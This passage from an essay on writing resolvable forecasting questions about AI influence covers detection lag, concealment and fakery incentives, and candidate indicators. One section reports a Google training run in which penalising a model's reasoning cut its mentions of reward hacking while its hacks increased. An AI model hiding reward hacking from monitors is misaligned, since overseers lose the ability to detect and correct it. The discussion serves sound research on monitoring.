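Kim and colleagues warn against reducing power to resources such as money. Under Dahl's definition, lobbying shows power only if a legislator votes differently because of it. Whether one did is as hard to establish as what the agriculture minister would have done without her model. There is also no evidence in any of these cases that an AI system chose whom to fund.

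Some people see company power as the real concern. Kim and colleagues argue that control over AI is concentrating power in a few companies that face almost no transparency or accountability requirements. Companies own the models, decide how to train them and can pay lobbyists, so blaming "AI" for an outcome may protect the people who chose it. This view has the better evidence today, because people can read lobbying disclosures without a theory of what AI systems aim to do.

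The opposing view is that company power is a separate question from AI influence. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, executives and shareholders are at risk too, because competition could force them to hand AI systems decisions they would rather keep. A company's revenue and political connections could grow while its managers understood less and less of what its systems were doing. An index of company power would rise in that case, as it would if the managers were in charge.

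Forecasting platforms already have questions about companies. As of November 2025, 59 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Yes at 6% on *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024). A related question on whether a single AI company would dominate the world economy also stood at 6%. A Yes to either would be very important, but forecasters would still need a separate question on whether the company's leaders or its AI systems were making the decisions.

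The two views also lead to different remedies. If a developer tuned the agriculture minister's model to favour large farms, disclosure rules or a competing supplier could help. If the tendency came from training and nobody had noticed it, the developer would have nothing to disclose, and a competitor's model trained on similar material might do the same.

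## Events that come to light after the deadline

If nobody has noticed a tendency in a model, it can't be used to resolve a question, even if it has already changed a government's decisions. Evidence that emerges after the deadline can also spoil questions about much simpler events, such as a company selling a few bitcoin.

### A sale in May and a filing in June

Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy) had not sold any bitcoin since 2022. Polymarket offered contracts on whether it would sell any by certain dates, including May 31, 2026. On June 1, Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, disclosed that the company had sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31, leaving it with 843,706.

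Galaxy (2026), a crypto finance company, reports that the price of Yes on the May 31 contract jumped from 10 cents to about 80 cents. At 1 p.m. that day, Polymarket added a note saying that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify", and the price fell below one cent within seconds. Traders twice challenged a proposed answer of No, which sent the question to a vote of UMA token holders. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6% of the voting power supported No, but this is a share of tokens and doesn't show how many people agreed.

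*Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* (Cross, 2026) gives the original rule, under which the contract would resolve Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the contract's title. The main sources were company information and on-chain data, the public record of bitcoin transfers. Traders who had bet on Yes argued that the company's filing proved a sale in time, since its figures ran only to 4 p.m. on May 31, eight hours before the deadline. They also pointed out that Polymarket had left the contract open for trading on June 1, which made little sense if the answer was already fixed.

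Traders on the other side argued that nobody had publicly confirmed a sale by the deadline, so there was no basis for resolving the contract. A trader known as willo2 had noticed in on-chain data that the company moved about $30 million of bitcoin to an exchange a few days before the filing, but a company can do that without selling, and the sale it later disclosed was worth a twelfth as much.

The Yes reading fits the original rule better, because the rule set a deadline for the sale but not for the evidence. Polymarket's documentation page *Resolution* also says that clarifications can't change a question's fundamental intent, and this one changed what traders had to predict. The lopsided vote is weak evidence for the No reading, because the voters could see Polymarket's note and, according to Galaxy, which held Yes shares, they have never overturned such a note. Two traders sued Polymarket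 on July 3, as The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports.

The June 30 contract resolved Yes because of the same filing (Coin Insider's *Polymarket Splits Strategy BTC Sale Markets*). Anyone who later inferred the sale date from the two results would conclude that Strategy sold in June.

### Why the reported volumes differ

News reports gave different figures for how much trading the dispute involved. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) put it at more than $60 million, Cross at $175.2 million and Galaxy at $301 million. Most of the difference comes from when each reporter checked and whether the figure covered one deadline or the whole series.

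Accrue's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by ___ ?* shows $6.1 million in trading on the May 31 contract, apparently from before the filing. During the dispute, Coin Insider's *Strategy BTC Sale Sparks $14M Polymarket Dispute* (2026) reported $145.1 million for that contract and $175.8 million for all the deadlines, so Cross's figure is almost certainly for the whole series. People kept trading while they waited for the vote, and by June 4 the total in CryptoSlate's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?* (2026) was $400.5 million, apparently also for the series. If the other deadlines still accounted for about $31 million of that, the May 31 contract had reached about $370 million, which is consistent with Galaxy's figure from the day before.

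None of these figures is the amount people paid. Protos' *Polymarket volume misreported as data providers double-count trades, report* cites someone affiliated with Polymarket who says that its website shows notional volume, which counts each contract as a dollar whatever its price. A trader who bought 700,000 Yes shares at 76 cents spent $532,000, and one who bought the same number at one cent spent $7,000, but each purchase added $700,000 to the volume. Paradigm's *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (2025) also found that most outside dashboards added together two records of the same trade, which roughly doubled the total. This double-counting probably doesn't explain the differences here, since the reported figures seem to come from Polymarket's own page.

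### One probability for an event and its discovery

Polymarket's note changed the question from whether a sale happened to whether the public knew of one by May 31. Forecasters answering this kind of question have to predict both the event and its discovery. The time between an event and the first public evidence of it is the detection lag.

Suppose a question closes after T years. Let f(t) be the probability density of the event's date, which says how likely the event is to happen around time t, and let D(s) be the chance that the public learns of it within s years of its happening. Then:

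P(Yes) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) × D(T − t) dt

To estimate the chance that an event happens and is discovered before the deadline, a forecaster can multiply, for each possible date, the chance that the event happens around then by the chance of discovery in the time left, then add up the results.

For example, a forecaster wants to know whether a certain ministry will start letting software award contracts without an official's approval. She thinks this will happen at a rate of 10% a year, so f(t) = 0.1e^(−0.1t). She expects discovery to take two years on average, with the same chance each month until the change is discovered, so the lag is exponential and D(s) = 1 − e^(−s/2). The question closes after four years.

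The chance that the event happens in time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. The chance that it happens and the public knows by the deadline is:

∫₀⁴ 0.1e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−(4 − t)/2)) dt ≈ 0.196

That is about 20%. If the question also counts events from the first four years that come to light in the next two, (4 − t) becomes (6 − t) in the second bracket and the answer rises to 28%. The table breaks these totals down by the year of the event.

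| Year of the event | Chance it happens then | Happens then and known by end of year 4 | Happens then and known by end of year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.1% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 4.1% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 7.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| All four years | 33.0% | 19.6% | 28.0% |

Most of the loss comes from events that happen late in the period. Before the deadline, the public learns about more than four-fifths of the events in the first year, but only about a fifth of those in the fourth.

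Another forecaster might expect instant discovery but think the event only about half as likely in any year, at a rate of 5.5%. He would also answer 20%, so the same forecast can reflect different views of how likely the ministry is to hand over its contracts. Even if the question resolves No after four years, the first forecaster's assumptions imply a 17% chance that the ministry has already handed them over.

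Changes in disclosure can also look like changes in influence. If a new transparency law cut the average lag from two years to six months, the chance of a Yes would rise from 20% to 29% even if ministries did nothing differently. Forecasters comparing Yes rates before and after the law might think AI was gaining influence faster.

The lag matters much less when it is short compared with the question's period. Strategy disclosed its sale within six days. If an event has a rate of 10% a year, a one-week lag lowers the probability that a one-year question resolves yes by about 0.2 percentage points. The Strategy contract went wrong because the sale fell in the final week. With a new deadline every few months, a sale was fairly likely to fall just before one of them.

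### How long discovery takes

Covert political campaigns can stay unknown until well after the vote they were meant to affect. In September 2017, Facebook announced that accounts probably run from Russia had bought about 3,000 Facebook adverts, many on divisive political subjects. The announcement came ten months after the American presidential election and 27 months after the first adverts, which dated from June 2015. If a question about whether foreign accounts would secretly buy such adverts before the election had used a "known by" rule, it would have resolved No on election day.

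Campaigns that use AI to influence opinion can go undiscovered for months. In an experiment close to what forecasters mean by such influence, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They posted the comments between November 2024 and March 2025, but the forum's users didn't learn that AI had written them until April 2025, up to five months later.

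A developer may also know about an incident before telling the public. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its Claude model, and it described the campaign publicly in November. Better monitoring would help the company notice a campaign sooner, but only a faster decision to publish would shorten the two-month delay that followed.

Official statistics have a more predictable lag, but the first figure may be revised. In August 2024, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overcounted the number of jobs in March 2024 by 818,000. Its final figure, published in February 2025, was 598,000. A question on whether the overcount would exceed 700,000 would have resolved Yes from the first figure and No from the second. Publication dates can also slip. A government shutdown delayed the jobs report for September 2025 by almost seven weeks, and the bureau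 never published an unemployment rate for October because nobody had carried out the survey.

A few cases like these can't establish an average lag for AI influence, and a larger collection would probably underestimate it. For example, a list of 2025 incidents compiled in December 2026 would leave out any that take more than two years to come to light. A forecaster could reduce this bias by using older incidents, but disclosure rules and AI systems were different then. Some events will never come to light because somebody hides them, so no average lag can include them.

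### Separate dates for the event and the evidence

Galaxy recommends that platforms label every market as event-based or confirmation-based when it opens, and never use later notes to change the label. This would have prevented the Strategy dispute with almost no effort. An event-based question still needs a date by which the evidence must appear, or a No resolution might never become final.

Polymarket has used such dates in other markets. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of how UMA voters have ruled, describes a market on whether an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more would happen before August 2025. The earthquake had to happen by the deadline, but it could appear on the US Geological Survey's list up to a week later. If one appeared just before the deadline, the market stayed open for 24 hours in case the agency revised the magnitude. In markets on executive orders, the order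 had to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, by noon the next day. Otherwise the market resolved No, even if the president had signed the order.

The executive order rule will produce some false negatives, but traders know the rule before they bet. The Strategy contract needed only one more sentence, for example one saying that a sale before the deadline would count if the company disclosed it no later than a week after the deadline.

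A week after the deadline is enough for earthquakes and for companies that report regularly, but questions about influence may need years. In the ministry example, waiting two extra years catches 85% of the events that happen before the deadline. Catching 95% would take slightly more than four extra years, which would double the life of the question. Forecasters would wait longer for their scores, and the answer might come too late to be an early sign of growing influence.

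The wait also biases checks of forecasters' records, because a question can resolve Yes as soon as evidence appears but can't resolve No until the final date for evidence. If a platform checked its forecasters' record after four years using only resolved questions, every ministry question in the sample would have resolved Yes, and correct forecasts of 28% would look far too low. The platform should leave out all of these questions, including those that resolved early, until the final date for evidence has passed.

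For official statistics, the question writer must choose between the first published figure and a revised one. The first figure is available sooner and can't change later, but using it makes the question partly about the agency's errors. UMA voters generally prefer final data when a market's rules don't specify which figure to use. If the source is a website that overwrites its old figures, the question writer should arrange for someone to save a dated copy. Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* describes a market on cuts to US government diversity contracts that resolved 50–50 because the numbers on the named site changed after trading began.

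### Paired questions and corrected scores

Asking two questions gives an early answer and a better one later. The first could be whether the public will know by the end of year four that the ministry lets software award contracts. The second could be whether the ministry will have started doing so by then, judged on evidence published by the end of year six. The forecaster in the example would answer 20% and 28%. The eight-point difference is her probability that the ministry starts by the end of year four but the public only finds out in the following two years. A much larger difference from other forecasters would show that they expected slower disclosure.

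Asking two questions doubles the work for forecasters and resolvers, and some people will confuse the questions unless their titles make the difference obvious. On a market, a second contract could also split a small number of traders, leaving both contracts thinly traded. Asking both is still the best option for questions about influence, because the second question is easy to write once the author has defined the event.

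A platform could instead resolve a single question provisionally. It would record No at the deadline, tell everyone that the answer might change, and check again two years later. Readers get a prompt answer, but they may forget that it is provisional and cite the No as final.

Correcting the answer can reverse the ranking of forecasters. Suppose one person gives the event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and both are scored by squared error, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). If the question provisionally resolves No, they score 0.04 and 0.36. If evidence then shows that the event happened before the deadline, their scores become 0.64 and 0.16, and the second forecaster ranks higher.

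The platform also has to say in advance whether the provisional or the corrected score counts. If it pays prizes on the provisional answer, forecasters should predict what the public will know by the deadline, which means answering 20% in the ministry example. If only the corrected score matters, they should answer 28%. If the platform paid prizes on one score and ranked people on the other, forecasters would be unsure which probability to give.

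Corrections work best when forecasters aren't betting money. Galaxy notes that Polymarket can't reverse a resolution once UMA has finalized it, and can only refund traders. A platform that only scores forecasts can recalculate the scores, although anyone who used the old results to choose a team of forecasters or test an AI model would have to repeat that work.

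## Indicators that someone has reason to hide or to fake

Allowing extra time for evidence helps when disclosure is slow, but not when the only people who know what happened want to keep it quiet, or when somebody gains by inventing evidence. For any indicator of AI influence, a question writer should ask whose disclosure would resolve the question and what that party gains by staying silent or exaggerating.

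### Who gains by silence or exaggeration

The same party can have reasons both to hide an AI system's influence and to fake it. A retailer whose software chooses its suppliers might boast about this to investors and play it down to its staff.

| Who discloses | Possible reason for silence | Possible reason for exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| A company or agency that uses AI | Lawsuits, or staff who fear for their jobs | Looking modern to investors or voters |
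| An AI developer | New regulation, or lost customers | A reputation for powerful models |
| A government | Secrecy, or blame for bad decisions | Prestige, or an algorithm to blame for an unpopular cut |
| An AI system | Training that penalised mentioning a behaviour | Instructions to make dramatic claims |
| A forecaster with money at stake | A bet on No | A bet on Yes |

Developers can limit what the public learns by publishing late or disclosing little. In April 2025, Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google's safety report had come out weeks after the model and that an AI governance expert called it "meager". A company's embarrassing admissions are usually more credible than its flattering announcements.

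Some forecasters have money at stake in the questions they judge, such as UMA voters who have bet on the markets they vote on. Bettors can also put pressure on a question's sources. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of the Times of Israel posted that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. His post affected a Polymarket contract on whether an Iranian missile would strike Israel on March 10. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian describes death threats from bettors who wanted him to rewrite the post. One message, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave him 90 minutes "to update the lie".

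A false edit to a map had already settled another contract. Polymarket relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank, to decide whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by mid-November 2025. According to 404 Media, the map showed a fake Russian advance on November 15, the bet resolved, and the advance then vanished. Responsible Statecraft attributes the edit to an apparent intervention by a member of the institute's staff. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that whoever made the edit had a bet. The institute now labels the map as unfinished while staff are editing it and adds a note when the day's changes are final. A question that uses a source like this should accept only the final version.

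### What silence is worth

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that software secretly makes most of a ministry's contract decisions. If it does, there is an 80% chance that somebody will report it. If it doesn't, there is still a 5% chance of a false report. When no report appears, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(influence, given no report) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

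Silence is reassuring here because a real case would probably have been reported. If people report only 20% of real cases, the 0.20 in the formula becomes 0.80 and the answer is 8.6%, so the forecaster learns very little from silence.

| Share of real cases that people report | Chance of influence after no report | Chance of influence after a report |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
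| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, a report is equally likely whether or not the ministry has handed over its decisions, so neither a report nor the lack of one changes the forecast.

Concealment also makes a Yes less trustworthy. If any report is enough for a Yes and people report 80% of real cases, the question resolves Yes 12.5% of the time, and 36% of those resolutions are false positives. If people report only 20% of real cases, it resolves Yes 6.5% of the time, and 69% of those resolutions are false positives. Requiring confirmation of each report would remove some false positives but also lose some real cases.

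Silence from several sources is stronger evidence than silence from one only if they could have found out separately. If ten independent sources would each report a real case 20% of the time, with the same 5% rate of false reports, silence from all ten would lower the forecast from 10% to about 2%. If all ten depend on the same press office, their silence is little more informative than one source's, and the forecast stays close to 8.6%.

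The reporting rate is hard to know because the unreported cases are missing from the record. A government could estimate it by thoroughly investigating a random sample of its agencies. If investigators found ten agencies where software made the decisions, and only two had been in the news, the reporting rate would be roughly 20%. The rate might not stay at 20%, since the agencies that depend most on AI could have the most to lose by admitting it. ZA50, the question about developers shutting down their own systems, has the same weakness.

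### When a penalty reduces disclosure

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, which means scoring highly in training through a shortcut the developers did not intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

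Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

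Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

The 61% figure overstates how much the model stopped disclosing, though, because it counts terms rather than hacks. If hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 in its reasoning, and 80 of the later 126. Mentioned hacks would therefore have fallen by only about a tenth, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46.

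Something similar could happen in an institution without anyone planning it. If a bank doesn't promote branch managers who report errors by its lending software, the managers it does promote will tend to be those who report few errors, either because their software makes fewer or because they keep quiet. But one small training run can't show how large this effect would be among people. Unlike the model, managers have colleagues who may expose them, and they may fear being caught.

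An institution can also punish concealment separately, but the punishment has to be large. Suppose a company must pay $1 million if it reports an incident and has a 10% chance of being caught if it conceals the incident. Concealment is cheaper on average unless the penalty for it exceeds $10 million.

US aviation regulators take the opposite approach and reward disclosure. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This brings in reports that regulators would otherwise never see, but it makes the number of reports a poor measure of safety, because it can rise when pilots become more willing to report. A count of AI incidents would have the same problem if a government introduced similar protection.

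### People posing as AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum supposedly open only to AI agents, launched on January 28, 2026. Within days, posts there announced a new religion and declared humanity obsolete, and the forum claimed 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind those agents. A question on whether a million AI agents would join a social network could have resolved Yes based on the forum's own figure.

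Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell the two apart by the timing of their posts. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent acting without human prompting should post fairly regularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account with an average gap of four hours and a standard deviation of one hour would score 0.25.

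Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages are rough, because a technical fault can make an agent post irregularly, and a person can tell an agent that posts on schedule exactly what to write. Li's best check came from a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular accounts had attentive operators, but either the operators or the agents could have written the posts.

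Other accounts of Moltbook differ on how much the agents did by themselves. An expert quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) said that nothing happened there "without explicit human direction". Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, accepts that some posters were people posing as agents but considers many exchanges authentic. Both could be right, since a person can give an agent a personality and then leave it to write. A question about autonomous agents should therefore specify how much human direction it allows.

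Polymarket offered a contract on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human by February 28. The rules, reproduced by the market data site Struct, excluded people pretending to be bots. But a human could openly file the suit on an agent's behalf, and it would count even if a court threw it out. A trader who bought 10,000 Yes shares at ten cents each could therefore have made $9,000 by filing a hopeless claim. An apparent lawsuit soon followed. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) dismissed it as a stunt because an agent has no legal personhood. In the last trades Struct lists, Yes shares sold for 99.9 cents. Requiring a judge to let the case proceed would have made the event much harder to stage.

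### Companies that overstate their AI

Companies have faked AI activity for money too, and US authorities have brought several cases.

- In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about AI. They paid $400,000 in total. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in machine learning that chose investments, but the SEC found that it did not.
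- In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about software that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. The company claimed that the software removed the need for human order-taking, although most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine.
- In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that Nate's AI completed purchases without human help. According to the prosecutors, the true automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines did the work.

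The allegations against Nate matter for EX30, the question about autonomous purchasing, because one of its criteria counts users of AI products designed to buy things autonomously. If the prosecutors are right, Nate's customers could have counted towards a Yes even though people, not AI, made all the purchases.

These cases can't show how common exaggeration is, and the penalties may not deter a company that hopes to raise tens of millions of dollars. The cases also concern claims made to investors, and a chief executive who vaguely tells a conference that AI "runs" the purchasing department takes much less risk. A question writer can reduce the problem by asking for a specific quantity, such as the share of orders that no employee handled, from a source with little reason to inflate it. Companies have less reason to exaggerate in the Census Bureau's business survey than in a press release,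 because their individual answers to the survey are confidential.

### How intelligence analysts choose warning signs

Intelligence analysts have long worked with sources that hide or invent information. In the CIA manual *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer advises analysts to list the rival explanations and ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between them. A high temperature, for example, shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

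If different firms start winning a ministry's contracts after it adopts an AI model, either the model or the officials who set its criteria could be responsible. If the winners change again when the supplier updates the model, although the officials have changed nothing, that would be a better sign of the model's influence. Suppose a forecaster thinks this second change has a 60% chance of happening if the model is responsible and a 5% chance if the officials are. Seeing it would raise the forecaster's probability that the model is responsible from 10% to 57%. A minister's boast about AI, with a 60% chance if the model is responsible and a 50% chance if the officials are, would raise it only from 10% to 12%.

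Heuer also warns that reports may agree because they share an origin. Ten articles based on one press release are no more reliable than the press release. A question about a ministry would be safer if it drew on independent sources, such as procurement records, a losing bidder's evidence in court and interviews with staff.

Forecasting questions also work better when they rely on signs that are hard to hide or fake. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguishes signals, which an honest person and a liar can send equally easily, from indices, which are tied to what somebody can or will do. A press release about AI is a signal. If a ministry closes the office that used to evaluate bids and still awards as many contracts, that is closer to an index, because a ministry that wanted to hide its reliance on AI would have to keep paying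 for an idle office. The ministry might have moved the work to a contractor instead, so a forecaster would have to check that too.

Another CIA manual, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), recommends making a separate list of expected signs for each scenario and reviewing the lists regularly. Making the lists in advance makes it harder to treat whatever happens as proof of a favourite theory. People who suspect concealment are especially prone to this mistake, because they can take a lack of evidence as a sign that someone has hidden it well. In the ministry example, silence raises the forecast above 10% only if real cases are less likely than false ones to produce a report.

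### Filings, whistleblowers and outside auditors

When filings are mandatory, a missing filing is more informative only if people comply. US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a 2020 executive order. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agency lists it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate data. In Britain, The Guardian found in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the government made registration mandatory earlier that year. Ministries were using AI, so a forecaster who took the missing entries as evidence that they weren't would have been badly wrong.

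A filing can also be complete but secret. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law exempts individual reports from public records requests and provides for an anonymised annual summary from 2027. A question could resolve on the number of incidents in that summary, but not on what happened at a particular company.

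Whistleblowers can reveal what filings leave out. The SEC pays them 10–30% of the money it collects in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million, which gives employees a reason to expose false claims to investors. But employers can also pressure employees to stay quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit paperwork to take away departing employees' vested shares if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after Vox reported on them. Whistleblowers are also useful only when someone inside the organisation knows what is happening.

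According to Cheng, Google's earlier model Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

Outside auditors could look for such problems directly. Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed that by December 31, 2026 they will hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A question on whether all six will hire an auditor on time would be easy to resolve, but a Yes would not show what the auditors found.

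Who chooses and pays auditors also matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. AI influence is harder to measure than pollution, but auditors' incentives are similar in both cases.

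The six companies' auditors would be more useful to forecasters if someone other than the companies assigned them and they had to publish their findings, including failures. A question about the accord could be whether, by the end of 2027, an outside auditor of any of the six will have published a report identifying a safety control the company failed to meet. A No would be weak evidence that the controls worked, since the companies might not let their auditors publish.

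## Nine candidate indicators tested

Published audits would help with some questions about AI influence, but forecasters also need to know which questions existing records could resolve. The table rates nine candidate indicators on the problems that have spoiled other questions. "Attribution" means how well a Yes would show that an AI system, rather than its maker or user, had gained influence. The last column shows how much a forecaster would learn from a No.

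| Candidate | Clear wording | Attribution | Detection lag | Hard to hide or fake | What a No tells us |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Law or order letting AI decide without prior approval | Good | Fair | Short* | Good* | Some |
| 2. Audited spending by AI agents without approval | Fair | Good | Medium | Fair | A lot |
| 3. AI share of GDP | Fair* | Poor | Medium | Good | Little |
| 4. AI does 90% of a top executive's job (EX50) | Poor | Fair | Long | Poor | Little |
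| 5. Mass exclusion from accounts, voting or travel (CX30) | Poor | Poor | Short | Fair | Little |
| 6. Developer shuts down a power-seeking system (ZA50) | Poor | Fair | Long | Poor | Little |
| 7. AI companies' political spending | Good | Poor | Short* | Fair* | Little |
| 8. Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Good | Fair | Short | Good | A lot |
| 9. Survey of personal reliance on AI (ZZ37) | Fair | Fair | Short | Fair | Some |

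An asterisk marks a rating based on a published rule or record. The other ratings are judgments, and a reasonable person could change many of them by one step. The ratings for EX50, CX30, ZA50 and ZZ37 apply to the wording McCaslin and colleagues published, while the ratings for the other five indicators assume a careful author writes the question.

### Laws that let software decide

If a question asks only whether a government will let computers make official decisions, the answer is already Yes. *Use of automated decision making by government*, a 2024 consultation paper from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, counted 46 instances of legislation that authorised automated decisions.

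An Australian law from August 2026 goes further. It allows the chief executive of the agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) to have computer programs make some decisions that involve discretion. The NDIS pays for support for disabled people, and the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) wrote in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* that they knew of no precedent for such a power in Australian law.

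The programs get very little discretion, though. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive must first write a decision tree, which lists objective circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. For example, a program could approve a piece of equipment if it costs less than a set amount, is on an approved list and fits the person's plan. A human decides any claim that the tree doesn't cover. A question about software exercising discretion could therefore resolve Yes even though officials had made every judgment in advance. A question writer can word the question well by excluding software that only follows rules people wrote out in full.

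This indicator rates only fair on attribution because a law shows that software has formal authority, but not who shaped its decisions. The law can also make the software's role harder to see. Under the Australian act, a program's decision counts as the chief executive's for all purposes. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials drafting such laws to nominate a person with ultimate responsibility. A question on whether a law will name an AI system as the decision-maker could therefore resolve No however many decisions software makes.

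Australia's public records are unusually good, and a resolver could use some of them now. The Federal Register of Legislation shows that the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) is in force. Before the agency automates a discretionary decision, it must publish the proposed decision tree on its website for seven days and then register it. It must also publish a list of the legal provisions it has automated. These rules justify the ratings for detection lag and resistance to hiding. NDIS (2026) did not include automation in its August list of changes already in effect, so records of actual use may not exist yet.

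More records will become available from December 10, 2026, when Australian privacy rules start requiring organisations to disclose the types of decisions their computer programs make, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

A No answer would be only somewhat reassuring, because software can influence decisions without a new law. In Australia, a program that only recommends a decision generally needs no statutory authority. Brennan and colleagues describe an aged-care tool that generates funding outcomes that human assessors must accept. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that British law now permits most fully automated decisions by default, subject to safeguards such as a right to contest them. A British ministry could therefore hand a whole class of decisions to software without any new law for a forecaster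 to count.

Governments are also restricting automated decisions. From July 2027, California's No Robo Bosses Act will bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate its output, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). Canada already requires a human to make the final decision in the two highest-impact categories of federal automated decisions, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Counting only new permissions would miss both rules, so it makes sense to count new restrictions separately.

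Utah's prescription pilots show why the question writer also has to define "official order". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) is public and lets software renew prescriptions, but it is a 12-month contract. It should count as an official order if the question is about authority, but not if the question is about permanent changes to the law.

### Agents' purchases, GDP and political money

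Spending by AI agents has the best attribution rating because it reflects decisions that nobody reviewed. The rating isn't perfect because a company may still have told its agents which suppliers to prefer. The wording is no better than fair because standing permissions, such as an instruction to reorder flour, make "without approval" hard to define.

Company accounts show how much a business spent, and procurement registers such as USAspending.gov list the winners and values of government contracts, but neither shows whether a person or software made the choice. Payment data are more promising. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides for a separate signed authorisation when an AI agent buys something while its user is absent. Payment companies could use such records to count unsupervised purchases, but whoever resolves the question would need a published total.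 A question writer who can't find last year's total should assume that next year's won't be published, and pay for an audit.

The lag is medium because an annual audit would take months. A company would struggle to hide purchases from auditors who could see its full ledger, but it could fake automation by having contractors do the buying, as prosecutors say the shopping app Nate did. If auditors checked a good sample of companies and found little unsupervised spending, that would be real evidence that those companies had not handed over their purchasing to AI systems.

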